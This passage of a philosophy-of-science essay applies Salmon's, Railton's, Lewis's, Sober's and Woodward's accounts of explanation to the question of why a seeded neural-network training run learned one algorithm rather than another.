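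The figure of 0.05 means that about 95% of seeds lead to B, so the run learned A because of something unusual in its random numbers, and the recipe alone would rarely have been enough. Railton's own examples are about results that would have happened anyway, whereas this result could easily have been different. For a run of R′ that learned B, the same figures would mean that almost any seed would have led to B. However, these figures concern replacing the whole seed. To find out whether changing one starting weight could have switched this run to B, the team would need an experiment like those of Kwok and colleagues.

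We learn more from the figure by comparing it with the 30% for recipe R. Removing weight decay makes A less common, so it resembles the herbicide, and the run with seed 23 resembles the plant that survived. Nobody can go back and leave the same plant unsprayed, but the team can run R with seed 23, keeping the same starting weights and data order. If this run also learns A, removing weight decay wasn't needed for A with this seed. If it learns B, removing weight decay led to A with this seed, even though it makes A less common overall. We can't tell from the two percentages which result R would give with seed 23.

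By Railton's definition, a statement can count as explanatory information even if it conveys very little. He concedes that "the ideal text contains more than a hundred words of English" would qualify, but puts it at the very bottom of the scale. The figure of 0.05 ranks well above that statement, but well below an answer that identifies the feature of seed 23's starting weights that led to A.

Unlike in the uranium and milkweed cases, there should be a reason why this run learned A rather than B. In deterministic mode, the ideal text for seed 23 contains that reason. Railton refuses to say why a nucleus decayed rather than stayed intact, on the grounds that there is nothing more to know. A team that answers "it had a 5% probability, and it happened" can't use that defence, because it has not yet found the reason.

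## Salmon's account: statistical relevance and uniform reference classes

Wesley Salmon agreed with Railton that improbable events have explanations, but he thought explaining an event meant finding every factor that changes its probability, rather than deriving that probability from a law about the process. The seed is hard to leave out of such an explanation, because nothing changes the probability that a run learns A as much as fixing its seed.

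### Finding the factors that matter

Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* (1971) begins with arguments that meet all of Hempel's conditions but explain nothing. John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. Every man who does this avoids pregnancy, so we could have expected Jones to avoid it. Most colds clear up within a week after the patient takes vitamin C, but Salmon understood from controlled tests that just as many clear up without it. In an example he credits to Henry Kyburg, someone casts a dissolving spell on table salt, and the salt dissolves in water, as all salt under such a spell does.

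The premises of these arguments are true and the conclusions are certain or very probable. What is wrong is that the pills, the vitamin and the spell make no difference to the probability. Salmon therefore builds his account on statistical relevance. A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome O within a class K if:

P(O | K and C) ≠ P(O | K)

Birth control pills are irrelevant to pregnancy among men, because its probability is 0 with or without the pills, but they are highly relevant among fertile women.

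We can then give an explanation in four steps:

1. Take the starting class from the question. "Why did this run learn A?" is a question about a run of some kind, and that kind is the class.
2. Divide the class by every relevant factor and by no irrelevant ones.
3. Stop when each part is homogeneous, which means that no further factor changes the probability of the outcome within it.
4. State the probability of the outcome in every part, and say which part the case belongs to.

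Suppose the team pools its 1,000 runs of recipe R with its 1,000 runs of R′, the same recipe without weight decay. Of the 2,000 runs, 350 (17.5%) learned A. The rate was 30% among runs with weight decay and 5% among runs without it. To explain why the R′ run with seed 23 learned A, the team would give both the 30% and 5% rates and add that this run had no weight decay.

The 17.5% figure means little by itself. If the team had pooled 1,500 runs of R with 500 of R′, it would have been about 24%, while the 30% and the 5% would have stayed the same. The starting class also affects which factors the team can cite, since weight decay can't divide a class that contains only runs of R′.

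The ban on irrelevant factors prevents misleading divisions of the pool. Suppose 200 of R's runs started on a Monday, and 60 of them learned A, the usual 30%. If the team divided the pool into "Monday runs of R" and "all other runs", the first part would still have R's usual rate. But the second would mix the rest of R's runs with those of R′, and its 16% rate would not be accurate for either R or R′.

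### The same explanation for 5% and 95%

Salmon gave up his early idea that a factor should at least raise the probability of what it explains. He imagines a game with two biased pennies that the players use equally often. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, so half of all tosses land heads. If a toss lands heads and we learn that the player used the penny biased towards tails, the probability of heads drops from 50% to 10%, but Salmon thinks we have now explained the result. He then adds a fair penny to the game. If the player used that one, the probability stays at 50%, and he still thinks we have explained the result, because we know which of three kinds of toss it was.

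Seed 23's run is like the toss with the penny biased towards tails. Once we take account of weight decay, its probability of learning A falls from 17.5% to 5%. For a run of R′ that learned B, the probability of B rises from 82.5% to 95%. The two explanations cite the same factor and figures. If no other factor matters, there is nothing to add to either, so neither can be better than the other. Salmon can accept this because he doesn't think an explanation is an argument for expecting an event. He calls it "an attempt to assemble the factors that are relevant" to the event.

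The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes an odd consequence of Salmon's account. The facts that explain why a run learned A would also have explained why it didn't, if it hadn't. Salmon accepted this, although he knew many people would find it unintuitive. His reasoning is hard to resist if the class is homogeneous, but the runs of R′ may not form a homogeneous class.

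### Which divisions count

In 1971 Salmon distinguished true homogeneity from two weaker kinds. A class is epistemically homogeneous if nobody knows how to divide it further. It is practically homogeneous if we know what would divide it but can't do the sorting, as with coin tosses, whose starting conditions are too hard to measure. In his 1984 book, *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, he tried to define the true kind, objective homogeneity, without mentioning what anyone knows. *Objective Homogeneity Relativized* (Hanna 1986) sets out and simplifies Salmon's definitions.

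Salmon's account needs a rule for which ways of dividing a class are allowed. If every way were allowed, we could always divide the runs of R′ into those that learned A and those that learned B. The probability of A would be 1 in the first part and 0 in the second, and we would have learned nothing. Salmon therefore adopted the rule, from Richard von Mises's theory of probability, that we must be able to sort the cases without using their results. The rule also excludes divisions that describe the result in other words. Salmon's example is to pick out draws from an urn in which the ball's colour is at the opposite end of the spectrum from violet, which means picking out the red balls.

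A subtler trick encodes the results of an endless sequence of runs, in order, as the binary digits of a number, with 1 for A and 0 for B. The rule "choose the runs whose digit is 1" refers only to a number and a position, yet it selects exactly the runs that learned A. Such a number always exists, so Salmon required that a computer be able to carry out the sorting rule. If the results are truly random, no program can produce the digits, so this rule doesn't meet his requirement.

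His third case is the closest to a seeded run. A dishonest casino connects a roulette wheel to a device that tosses a penny. If the penny lands heads, the wheel stops on red, and if tails, on black. The wheel's results are random, and nobody could predict them from earlier spins. But anyone who sees the penny before the wheel stops can win every bet, so the spins are not a homogeneous class.

To cover such cases, Salmon allows us to sort events by earlier events. In Hanna's simplified version, a division counts if a computer could make it using a detector that responds to the earlier event. The computer must receive no information from the event we want to explain or from anything after it. A class is objectively homogeneous if no such division changes the probability of the outcome.

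### Dividing the runs by seed

The seed has the same role as the penny. It is in the configuration file before the run starts, and a program can read it without any information from the run. Salmon's definitions apply to infinite sequences, so suppose the team keeps running R forever and every seed keeps coming up. If we put the runs with seed 17 in one part and all the others in another, the probability of A is 1 in the first and about 0.3 in the second. The seed is therefore relevant, and R is not homogeneous. If we give every seed its own part, the probability of A is 1 or 0 in each.

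We can group runs by seed without knowing what they learned, so this doesn't rely on the result, even though the only known way to find out what a new seed produces is to train the network. A computer could also train a copy of the network in advance and sort the seed by what the copy learned. Salmon's rule limits the information the computer receives, not the amount of calculation it does, and Hanna even imagines it with unlimited powers of calculation. Sorting balls by whether they have the colour at the opposite end of the spectrum from violet does rely on the result, because nobody can know that a ball has that colour before seeing it.

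A better objection relies on a condition that Hanna removes. Salmon also required the selected earlier events to be scattered through their sequence in a mathematically random way. If the team works through the seeds in order, the seeds that lead to A aren't random in this sense, because a program can calculate which ones they are. Read literally, the condition would rule out dividing the runs by what their seeds lead to. But if a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the condition would also rule out dividing its tosses by the previous result, which obviously predicts the next one. Hanna uses this example to argue that the condition is a mistake. The argument is convincing, since making a class's results easier to calculate can hardly make the class more homogeneous.

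By Salmon's standards, the division by seed should count. The runs of R′ are therefore not homogeneous, and 5% is the wrong probability to use in explaining seed 23's run.

### What is left of the model

Salmon's 1971 paper includes a measure of how far a class is from homogeneity. For each case, we square the difference between the outcome's probability in the whole class and its probability in the homogeneous part that contains the case. We then average the squares and multiply by 4. The result is 0 for a homogeneous class and 1 for a class in which half the tosses are of a two-headed coin and half are of a two-tailed one.

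| Class | If only weight decay is relevant | If the seed is relevant too |
|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 pooled runs | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| The 1,000 runs of R | 0 | 0.84 |
| The 1,000 runs of R′ | 0 | 0.19 |

By this measure, dividing the pool by weight decay is only about 11% as effective as the full division. The figure for R′ is low because most seeds there lead to the same result, not because seeds matter less there.

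Salmon requires the final parts of the full division to have different probabilities, so we have to merge parts with the same probability. All the combinations of recipe and seed that lead to A go into one part, and all those that lead to B go into another. The team then explains seed 23's run by saying that its recipe and seed are one of the combinations that lead to A. This is a strange explanation and hardly what anyone wanted to know, though it is less trivial than repeating the result, because it was true before the run started.

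The label "leads to A" also displaces better explanations. Suppose researchers discover a feature of the starting weights that 250 of R's 1,000 runs have. Of these, 225 (90%) learned A, compared with 75 (10%) of the other 750. Most people would count this as progress. But Salmon has a rule for symptoms, which he applies to the barometer that falls before a storm. Once we know that the air pressure has dropped across the whole area, the barometer reading makes no further difference to the probability of a storm. The pressure "screens off" the reading, which then loses its explanatory value. Similarly, once we know that a run's seed leads to A, the feature of its starting weights makes no further difference to the probability that the run learns A. By Salmon's rule, the label would therefore replace the feature in the explanation.

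If we required only practical homogeneity, a weaker standard, then whether the 5% explains the run would depend on what is in the team's log. For a new seed, the runs of R′ are practically homogeneous, like coin tosses, because nobody can sort the seed without doing the training. Salmon allows us to use such classes when we assign a probability to a single case. But he calls it a serious methodological error to leave a class undivided when we can divide it, and the team can divide R′ after the first run with seed 23. Salmon developed objective homogeneity largely to keep explanations from depending on what people know in this way, which he had criticized in Hempel's account.

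Hanna proposes making homogeneity relative to a time. In his example, a device counts radioactive decays during three short periods and explodes at the end if there have been at least four. Each period has zero, one or two decays, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The probability of an explosion starts at about a third. If there are two decays in the first period, it rises to 11/16. If there are then none in the second, it falls to 1/4. Two in the third bring the total to four, and the device explodes. Hanna sees no objective reason to choose the probability at any one of these moments as the one that explains the explosion. If we always choose the last moment, the probability of almost any large-scale event will be close to 1.

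If radioactive decays determine the seeds for R′, we can keep the 5% under Hanna's proposal, but only because we choose to consider the runs from a time before the seeds are drawn.

Few reference classes outside physics are any more homogeneous. *Statistical Explanation*, an early reply to Salmon with the same title as his own paper, argues that scientific explanations cannot in general meet the homogeneity requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry takes a similar view of medicine and social science. There is good reason to think that physicists have left out no relevant factor in quantum mechanics, but no comparable reason to think so about recovery from an infection or juvenile delinquency, one of Salmon's main examples. The entry suggests that statistics in such fields explain why a rate is higher in one group than in another, not why a particular boy became delinquent.

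On this reading, the division by weight decay remains. If the team uses the same 1,000 seeds for both recipes, removing weight decay must change the result for at least 250 of them, since the number that lead to A falls from 300 to 50. This is true however finely we divide the seeds.

### Tracing the process

Salmon had hoped to define causes in terms of statistical relevance, or at least to do without a separate idea of cause, but he came to think this was impossible. If falling pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, the pressure screens off the reading from the storm. But we would find the same pattern of probabilities if the low reading caused the fall in pressure, which then caused the storm. Since the probabilities fit both stories, they can't be what makes one of them right.

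In his 1984 book, Salmon added causes in the form of physical processes. A causal process can carry a mark. If someone scuffs a baseball, the scuff is still there when the ball lands. A shadow can't carry a mark, because if we distort it at one point by holding something in the light, the distortion disappears as soon as the shadow moves on. An interaction happens when two causal processes meet and both stay changed afterwards, as when two cars collide and both are dented. On this account, which philosophers call the causal-mechanical model, we explain an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led to it and describing those that make it up.

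The weights in a computer's memory pass Salmon's test. When Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest possible amount, they in effect marked the process, and the mark spread until the changed network differed widely from the unchanged one. The loss curve on a researcher's screen is more like a shadow, because moving one point on the graph would not change the later points.

For seed 23's run, one part of the explanation would be the step-by-step history of the weights, which Railton's ideal text also contains. The other part would describe how the parts of the finished network work together to carry out A, because that is what "it learned A" consists of. Training doesn't fit Salmon's model perfectly, because both processes change in his interactions, but the stored training examples are the same after training as before. We would have to describe the electrical signals in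 the chip to find changes in both processes.

This is a better answer than "its seed leads to A", because it describes how the seed led there. It also doesn't need a probability, so it doesn't matter that every part of the division has a probability of 1 or 0. But it may include far too much. Christopher Hitchcock raised this kind of problem using billiards. A cue stick leaves chalk on the cue ball, which then transmits both momentum and some of the chalk to the eight ball. Salmon's model gives us no way to tell that only the momentum explains where the eight ball goes. A training run has over a thousand times more to keep track of than a billiard table, and early in training, a change to almost any weight can affect all the others. A complete trace would include whatever tipped the run towards A, but wouldn't distinguish it from everything else in the trace.

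Statistics can help researchers decide where in the trace to look. They could start with the feature that 90% of its runs shared with A, even though Salmon's screening-off rule would have excluded it. To find out whether the feature made the difference in a particular run, they would have to change it and train again.

### Whether larger probabilities explain better

Salmon's claim that a probability of 5% explains as well as one of 95% is still disputed. Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, argues that the size of a probability matters, and that the practice of physicists shows it. He calls people who agree with him elitists and people who agree with Salmon egalitarians. Hempel was a strict elitist who thought that improbable events had no explanation at all. Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, also holds that an explanation must make its event probable, although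 he accepts most of the criticisms of Hempel. Strevens is more moderate and thinks that we can explain improbable events, but not as well as probable ones.

Strevens's main evidence comes from the history of the theory of heat. In the nineteenth century, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules competed with the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. According to Strevens, the molecular theory caught up when physicists added statistics, because they could then show that molecules would very probably behave as gases do, rather than only that they might. He argues that if egalitarians were right, showing that this behavior was possible would have explained it as well as showing that it was almost certain, and the statistics would have added nothing.

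Elliott, in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the New Size Elitism*, replies that egalitarians don't believe this. Railton, for example, wants an explanation to give the exact probability. "It might happen" leaves that out, so it is a worse explanation whether the probability is high or low. On this view, the statistics improved the molecular theory by supplying the right probabilities, which happen to be high for gases.

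Elliott also answers an argument by Bradford Skow. An atom decays quickly, and one theory gave this a high probability while another gave it a low one. We should clearly prefer the first theory. Skow thinks we should prefer it because it explains the decay better, but Elliott thinks ordinary reasoning about evidence is enough to justify the preference. Suppose the team finds an unlabelled network that uses A and knows only that it came from either R or R′, with equal probability. Since A is six times as common under R, the probability that the network came from R is 0.3/0.35, or about 86%. This is a good reason to believe that it came from R, but it doesn't show that we would understand the network less well if it came from R′.

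*A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* (2020) looks for evidence in biology instead of physics, and concludes that biologists favoured theories that gave outcomes the correct probabilities, whether or not those probabilities were high. If so, we may learn more from Strevens's history about gases than about explanation in general, because a gas has so many molecules that almost all its large-scale behaviour has a probability close to 1.

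Elitists can point out that we often explain things by showing that they were likely. In 100 runs of R′, the probability that at least one learns A is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), and this seems a very good explanation of why the team found an A network at all. Salmon agrees that many trials can explain why improbable things happen from time to time, but he notes that this leaves open why one happened on a particular occasion. The 99.4% figure therefore does not explain what seed 23 learned.

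Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, rejects both the egalitarian and the elitist view. His best example is paresis, a disease of the nervous system that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in about a quarter of them. Jones and Smith both have untreated syphilis, but only Jones develops paresis. An egalitarian would say that syphilis, with its 25% chance of paresis, explains Jones's case just as well as the 75% chance of avoiding paresis explains Smith's. A strict elitist would say that we can explain only why Smith didn't develop it. Woodward thinks most of us would say the opposite, that syphilis explains why Jones has paresis but doesn't explain why Smith doesn't. On his account, syphilis explains Jones's paresis because Jones would not have developed it without syphilis, and the 25% figure adds nothing to that explanation. In his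 view, a theory can explain why an outcome has a certain probability, but the probability never explains the outcome.

| View | A run of R′ that learned A (5%) | A run of R′ that learned B (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only high probabilities explain | No explanation | Explained |
| Higher probabilities explain better | Explained, but less well | Explained better |
| Any correct probability explains | Explained | Explained equally well |
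| Probabilities don't explain single outcomes | The 5% explains nothing about this run | The 95% explains nothing about this run |

Woodward's example is a serious problem for Salmon because it doesn't rely on determinism. Even if syphilis led to paresis by pure chance, it would be odd to say that Smith avoided paresis because he had syphilis. It would be equally odd to say that seed 23's run learned A because weight decay was removed, since removing it makes A less common, unless that seed leads to B under R.

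The two sides also disagree less about a seeded run than they seem to. Egalitarians hold that two explanations can be equally good if both give the true probability. But Elliott observes that in a deterministic world, the true probability of everything that happens is 1, and that a short explanation is better the closer it comes to the full truth. Even for an egalitarian, then, a higher probability is usually a better approximation. The 95% for a run of R′ that learned B is close to 1, while the 5% for seed 23's run is far from it. If the team found a feature of the starting weights that most of the A runs shared and few others had, it could replace the 5% with a much higher figure, and both sides would call that a better explanation.

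## What "this run happened to learn algorithm A" explains

People describing a single network usually leave out the probability and write that the run "happened to" learn algorithm A. This can mean at least four things, which are relevant to different questions, and some can be true while others are false. For recipe R and seed 17, the team wanted to know why this run learned A, why it learned A rather than B, and why about 30% of R's runs learn A.

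### Four things people can mean

The writer often means that A had a chance below 1. Whether this is true depends on one's theory of chance and on how the seed got into the program. If the program took 17 from a precise clock, then on Loewer's theory A had a chance of about 0.3 just before the program read the clock. If someone typed in 17, the 0.3 is at most a general probability for runs whose seeds people pick blindly. In both cases, the writer hasn't named a cause of A. We learn that runs like this one often end differently, but not why this one ended in A rather than B. If the question is why 30% of runs learn A, the claim comes close to repeating the rate.

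Someone else may mean that the run nearly learned B, because a small change at the start would have switched it. The team can test this without a theory of chance, but it needs a measure of "small". It can measure a change to the weights by how far each one moves, but it can't use the gap between seed numbers, since seed 18 produces starting weights as unlike seed 17's as any other seed does. The team should therefore make 100 copies of seed 17's starting weights, nudge each copy slightly in a different way, and train them all on the same batches. If 40 copies learn B, the original run nearly did too. If all 100 learn A, it didn't come close, even though 70% of seeds lead to B. The result would help us understand this run by showing how easily a small change could have switched it, but it wouldn't identify what decided the outcome, and it has no bearing on the 30%.

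"Happened to" can also mean that nothing in the recipe favoured A over B. If this means that the two were equally likely, it is false of R, which leads to B 70% of the time. The weaker claim that R doesn't make A the likelier result is true, so anyone who asks why the run learned A rather than B shouldn't expect to find the answer in the recipe alone. But this claim doesn't explain why R leads to A 30% of the time, which depends on the recipe.

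Finally, the writer may mean that nobody selected for A. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and that this information can be negative. In his example, a CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead. If we are told that this was just coincidence, we learn that the causal history contains no plot, or at least no recent one. Similarly, "happened to" can rule out that the team tried seeds until one led to A. Nobody selected for A if the team settled on seed 17, and decided to report its run, before anyone knew the result. Selection matters most for the 30% figure, because a team that quietly dropped some of the B runs would get a higher one. It matters less for the run itself, because the program does the same thing with seed 17 whatever the reason for choosing it.

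One of these meanings can easily be true of a run when another is false. Suppose a researcher who wants a network that uses A tries three seeds that lead to B and stops at a fourth that leads to A. The researcher publishes this network because it uses A, so it is false that nobody selected for A. Yet a tiny change to its starting weights might still have led to B.

### Why A rather than B, if chance decided

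According to Lewis, we explain why one event happened rather than another by citing a part of its causal history that the other event's would have lacked. His example is his 1979 visit to Melbourne. He liked places with good friends, good philosophy, cool weather and plenty of trains, but this doesn't explain why he went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because it would have been among the causes of a trip to any of them. An invitation from Monash University does explain it, because it presumably wouldn't have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. Similarly, the training data and architecture of R don't explain why it learned A rather than another algorithm, because they would have been among the causes of either result.

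Lewis uses this idea to resolve a puzzle about chance. People readily explain chance events, yet they also think that when an outcome is a matter of chance, one thing happens rather than another for no reason. He thinks they are right on both counts. A radioactive atom's decay has a causal history that physicists can describe. But that history would have been the same if the atom had stayed intact, so it can't explain why the atom decayed instead. He adds that this is true whatever the probabilities are, so even a result with a 99.9% chance has no explanation of why it occurred rather than the alternative. Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, goes further and argues that a chance event can have a substantial explanation and still, in a sense, happen for no reason.

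Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this sort of position "an untenable compromise". If we can explain a chance event at all, Hitchcock argues, we can also explain why it happened rather than something else. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, sets out Hitchcock's test. A factor X is relevant to "Why A rather than B?" if it changes the probability of A once we take for granted that the result was one of the two:

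P(A | X and (A or B)) ≠ P(A | A or B)

In the team's pool of R and R′ runs, weight decay passes this test because A is more common among runs with weight decay (30%) than in the whole pool (17.5%). Weight decay is therefore relevant to why a run of R learned A rather than B, and would be even if every run's outcome were pure chance.

Sober objects that any factor that changes the probability of A in this test must also change the probability of B, so the test can't identify anything that favours the actual result. On his own rule, X explains why A occurred rather than B only if X describes causes of A that are also causes of B's not occurring, and X makes A more probable than B. The probability condition means that neither a coin's fairness nor a bias towards tails explains why it landed heads rather than tails. The condition about causes means that syphilis can't explain why a patient avoided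 paresis, even though most people with syphilis do avoid it.

The table applies both tests to the weight-decay setting.

| Run | Is the setting relevant, on Hitchcock's test? | Does it explain the result rather than the alternative, on Sober's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| R, learned A | Yes: A rises from 17.5% to 30% | No: B was still likelier |
| R, learned B | Yes: B falls from 82.5% to 70% | No: weight decay made B less likely |
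| R′, learned A | Yes: A falls from 17.5% to 5% | No: B was much likelier |
| R′, learned B | Yes: B rises from 82.5% to 95% | Yes: leaving out weight decay promoted B and made it likelier than A |

Lewis would answer no in all four cases, because the setting would have been the same whichever algorithm the run had learned. Sober's answers are closer to how people talk, since hardly anyone would say that a run of R′ learned A rather than B because it had no weight decay. But his rule also implies that a coin's 51% bias towards heads explains why it landed heads rather than tails, which seems too permissive. Sober can soften this with a measure he suggests, the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.02 for the coin and 0.9 for the last row of the table.

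Whether the recipe can explain what a run learned depends on the alternative being considered. If an urn contains 20% green balls and 80% red ones, on Sober's rule its contents can't explain why someone drew a green ball rather than a red one, but they do explain why the ball was green rather than purple. Similarly, if a third algorithm, C, would also fit the training data but recipe R can never produce it, R could explain why seed 17's run learned A rather than C.

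People can also mean different things by "rather than B". In Lipton's example, a peasant may explain a famine in India by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may explain it by the government's failure to keep reserves. They are plausibly asking different questions about the same famine. The team, too, might ask why this run learned A when 700 other runs of R learned B, or why it learned A when it would have learned B without weight decay. Weight decay answers the second question, provided that seed 17 really leads to B under R′, but not the first, because the 700 other runs had weight decay too.

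### When something did decide

Lewis's reason for refusing to answer doesn't apply in deterministic mode, because seed 17's run could have learned B only if something earlier had been different. A writer who uses "happened to" to mean "for no reason" is then mistaken, though "we don't know why" would be accurate.

Sober allows that a deterministic theory and a probabilistic theory can both be true of the same process, with objective probabilities between 0 and 1 even where the underlying process is deterministic. He concludes that a true deterministic theory can explain why the actual result occurred rather than any alternative, because it gives that result a probability of 1 and every alternative 0. A true probabilistic theory can explain this only for alternatives that were less likely than the actual result.

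Suppose someone draws a ball from the urn 1,000 times, with replacement, and gets 205 green balls and 795 red ones. The urn's contents explain why each of the 795 was red rather than green, but they don't explain why each of the 205 was green rather than red. A deterministic theory could explain all 1,000 draws, but it might need a separate physical explanation for each one. Sober counts both detail and unification as virtues, so he doesn't think the long explanation is a bad one.

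One program and a list of 1,000 seeds entail the results of all the runs of R, whereas deriving the draws from the urn would require a separate physical account of each draw. Understanding the results of the runs is harder than deriving them, because the way seed 17 led to A may have little in common with the way another seed did.

### "Because the seed was 17"

The shortest deterministic answer is "because the seed was 17". On Woodward's interventionist account of causation, this identifies a real cause, even though it sounds like a refusal to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E on this account if there is a possible intervention on C that would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation that affects E, if at all, only through C, as in a well-run randomized experiment. Changing the seed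 in a configuration file is an unusually clean intervention. If the team replaces 17 with 18 and leaves everything else alone, the run learns B.

Strictly, the run learned A because its seed was 17 rather than 18. Another seed that leads to A would have made no difference.

Changing the seed is a much worse way to test anything narrower. It changes the starting weights, the order of the data and the dropout at once, so the team can't tell which of them mattered. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports an experiment that isolates the order of the data, using networks that judge whether two shapes are the same. The networks all started from identical pretrained weights, so only the batches of training examples differed between seeds. In one of the two best configurations, two of the five seeds still did much worse than the others on all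 three sets of unfamiliar images, and in the other, one of the five did. The order of the data was therefore enough to determine whether a network found a solution that generalizes.

A cause can be real and still explain very little. On the interventionist account, an explanation should show how the result would have been different if the cause had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Coulomb's law, together with the wire's shape and charge, gives the strength of the field. We can use the same law to work out the field for more charge, a greater distance, or a wire bent into a loop. "Because the seed was 17" gives us no way to work out the result for seed 18 or 19. After 1,000 runs, the team knows the result for each seed it tried but has no pattern it can use to predict the next one.

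### Stability: what happens after a library update

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, grades causes by how well their connection with the effect survives changes in background conditions, an idea he borrows from Lewis. In Lewis's example, he writes a strong letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. Another candidate then takes a job elsewhere, people meet and marry who otherwise wouldn't have, and they have children who eventually die. Those deaths depend on the letter, but countless small differences would have broken the connection. By contrast, if you shoot someone at point-blank range, only something remarkable would prevent the death.

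Two conditional claims are involved when we call the seed a cause:

1. If the seed is 17, the run learns A.
2. If the seed is not 17, the run learns B.

The claim "if the seed were not 17, the run would not learn A" holds for about 70% of other seeds. Woodward thinks we care more about the stability of claims that link the presence of the cause to the effect, such as "if the seed is 17, the run learns A". In deterministic mode, that claim stays true when the day, the operator or the room's temperature changes, but it may not stay true after a library update. If the new version computes a different random sequence from 17, the run effectively has a new seed, and only about 30% of runs with new seeds learn A. Moving the program from a GPU to a CPU can have the same effect.

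A milder update might keep the same random sequence and change only the order of some additions. The run would then start from the same weights, but rounding differences would make it drift away from the old run. Whether it still learned A would depend on how easily small changes could have altered the original result, which the test with 100 nudged copies could show.

We could protect the claim by adding the library version and the machine to it. Woodward notes that a claim would be highly insensitive if it gave the precise relationship between the effect and all the factors that matter. But each added condition narrows the claim, and a claim that covers one seed, recipe and software version is of little use to anyone with another set-up. Woodward also distinguishes stability from having no exceptions. "Seed 17 leads to A" may hold every time the team runs it this year and still be fragile,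 because it would fail after an ordinary change that the team hasn't made.

Which changes count as ordinary is partly a matter of judgement. In Woodward's main example, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it. A steel barrier would have stopped the rock, but that possibility seems too far-fetched to make the connection between the throw and the breakage fragile. If Suzy had instead scratched her nose, and Billy had promised to throw a rock at the bottle if she did, her scratch would also have caused the breakage. That connection is fragile because it depends on Billy's promise. We find it less puzzling once we split it into two links, from the scratch to Billy's throw and from his throw to the breakage, because each link is less fragile than the whole.

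A seed is more like the scratch than the rock. The link from seed 17 to the starting weights depends entirely on the generator, much as the scratch depends on the promise. The link from those starting weights to algorithm A may be much more robust, and a better explanation would begin there.

### Proportionality and specificity

Philosophers who accept the interventionist account also ask whether a cause is described in the right amount of detail, a requirement they call proportionality. Suppose a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "It pecked because the card was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card. "The run learned A because the seed was 17" is too specific in the same way, since more than a billion other seeds would have led to A.

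The obvious fix is to answer "because its seed was one of those that lead to A", as Salmon's account did, but this makes things worse because the answer fits perfectly yet is nearly empty. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that interventionism in general faces this kind of difficulty because its standards tend to favor explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are virtually vacuous. For R, the seed is the low-level extreme and the list of all the A seeds is the high-level one.

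One way to avoid the empty answer is to require that the cases we group together work alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Strevens that does this. We start with a full causal story and remove every detail that the result doesn't need, but we may not group processes that are physically very different. For example, both a rock and a sonic boom can shatter a window, but "a rock or a sonic boom" is not an acceptable explanation. By this standard, the team could group the A seeds only if their runs reached A in similar ways. The starting weights those seeds produce might have something in common, even though the seed numbers don't.

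Critics find the similarity requirement vague. For example, two training runs can begin with very different weights and still develop the same parts of algorithm A in the same order. Whether the runs count as similar depends on whether we compare their individual weights or the parts of the algorithm they develop.

Specificity concerns how finely a cause controls its effect. A dimmer gives a different level of light for each position, while a switch gives only two levels. The seed resembles a dimmer in its effect on the exact final weights, because different seeds almost always give different weights. For the choice between A and B, billions of seeds give only two results, in no useful order. Nobody can work out which seed gives which weights without training, so the seed offers fine control only in principle.

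People also call a cause specific if it affects one thing and leaves others alone. The seed is not very specific in this sense either, because changing it changes the algorithm, every weight in the network, and the network's answers on many unfamiliar inputs. In the bracket experiment, a more specific intervention would be to add a few labelled strings such as `))((`, which the equal-count rule and the nested rule treat differently. This would directly affect which rule the networks learned, and probably little else.

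### A cause inside the run

The imagined feature of the starting weights is present in 250 of R's 1,000 runs. Of those, 90% learned A, compared with 10% of the rest. Suppose the feature is a rough version of one part of A that happens to be present before training, and seed 17's run has it. Then "the run learned A because a rough version of part of A was there at the start" is a far better explanation than "because the seed was 17". The team can use it to decide what to look for in networks with other seeds, and it could still hold after a library update changes the random number generator, since any generator will produce the feature in some networks.

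An explanation that cites the feature also satisfies more of the philosophers. On Sober's rule, the feature can explain why the run learned A rather than B, because it makes A nine times as likely as B. Lewis would accept the explanation if a run that learned B would have lacked the feature, and 675 of the 700 runs that did learn B lacked it.

But a correlation across runs doesn't show that the feature decided this one. To test that, the team has to remove the feature from seed 17's starting weights and train again on the same batches. Even if the run now learns B, the experiment needs a control, because early training is so sensitive that any change to the weights might have switched the run, whether or not it touched the feature.

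Suppose the team removes the feature in 100 slightly different ways, and 88 of the runs learn B. As a control, it makes 100 changes of the same size that leave the feature intact, and 6 of those runs learn B. In that case, the feature made the difference. If 85 of the control runs had learned B, the team would have learned that most changes of that size switch the run to B, and it should keep saying that the run "happened to" learn A. The team could also add the feature to seed 18's starting weights and see whether that run now learns A.

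If the experiment succeeds, it also helps to explain the 30%. Assume that the feature appears in a quarter of all sets of starting weights. Then:

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

The quarter might follow from the rule the program uses to draw starting weights. The team could then derive part of the rate instead of just counting runs, though the 90% and the 10% would still need explaining.

This explanation depends on weight decay. If the team uses the same 1,000 seeds for R′, the same 250 runs have the feature, because weight decay doesn't affect the starting weights. Only 50 runs of R′ learn A, so at most 20% of the runs with the feature can learn it. Woodward describes a similar case in which a gene produces a trait only if the organism develops between 15°C and 18°C. The feature favours A when weight decay is on, so the team should include that condition in its explanation.

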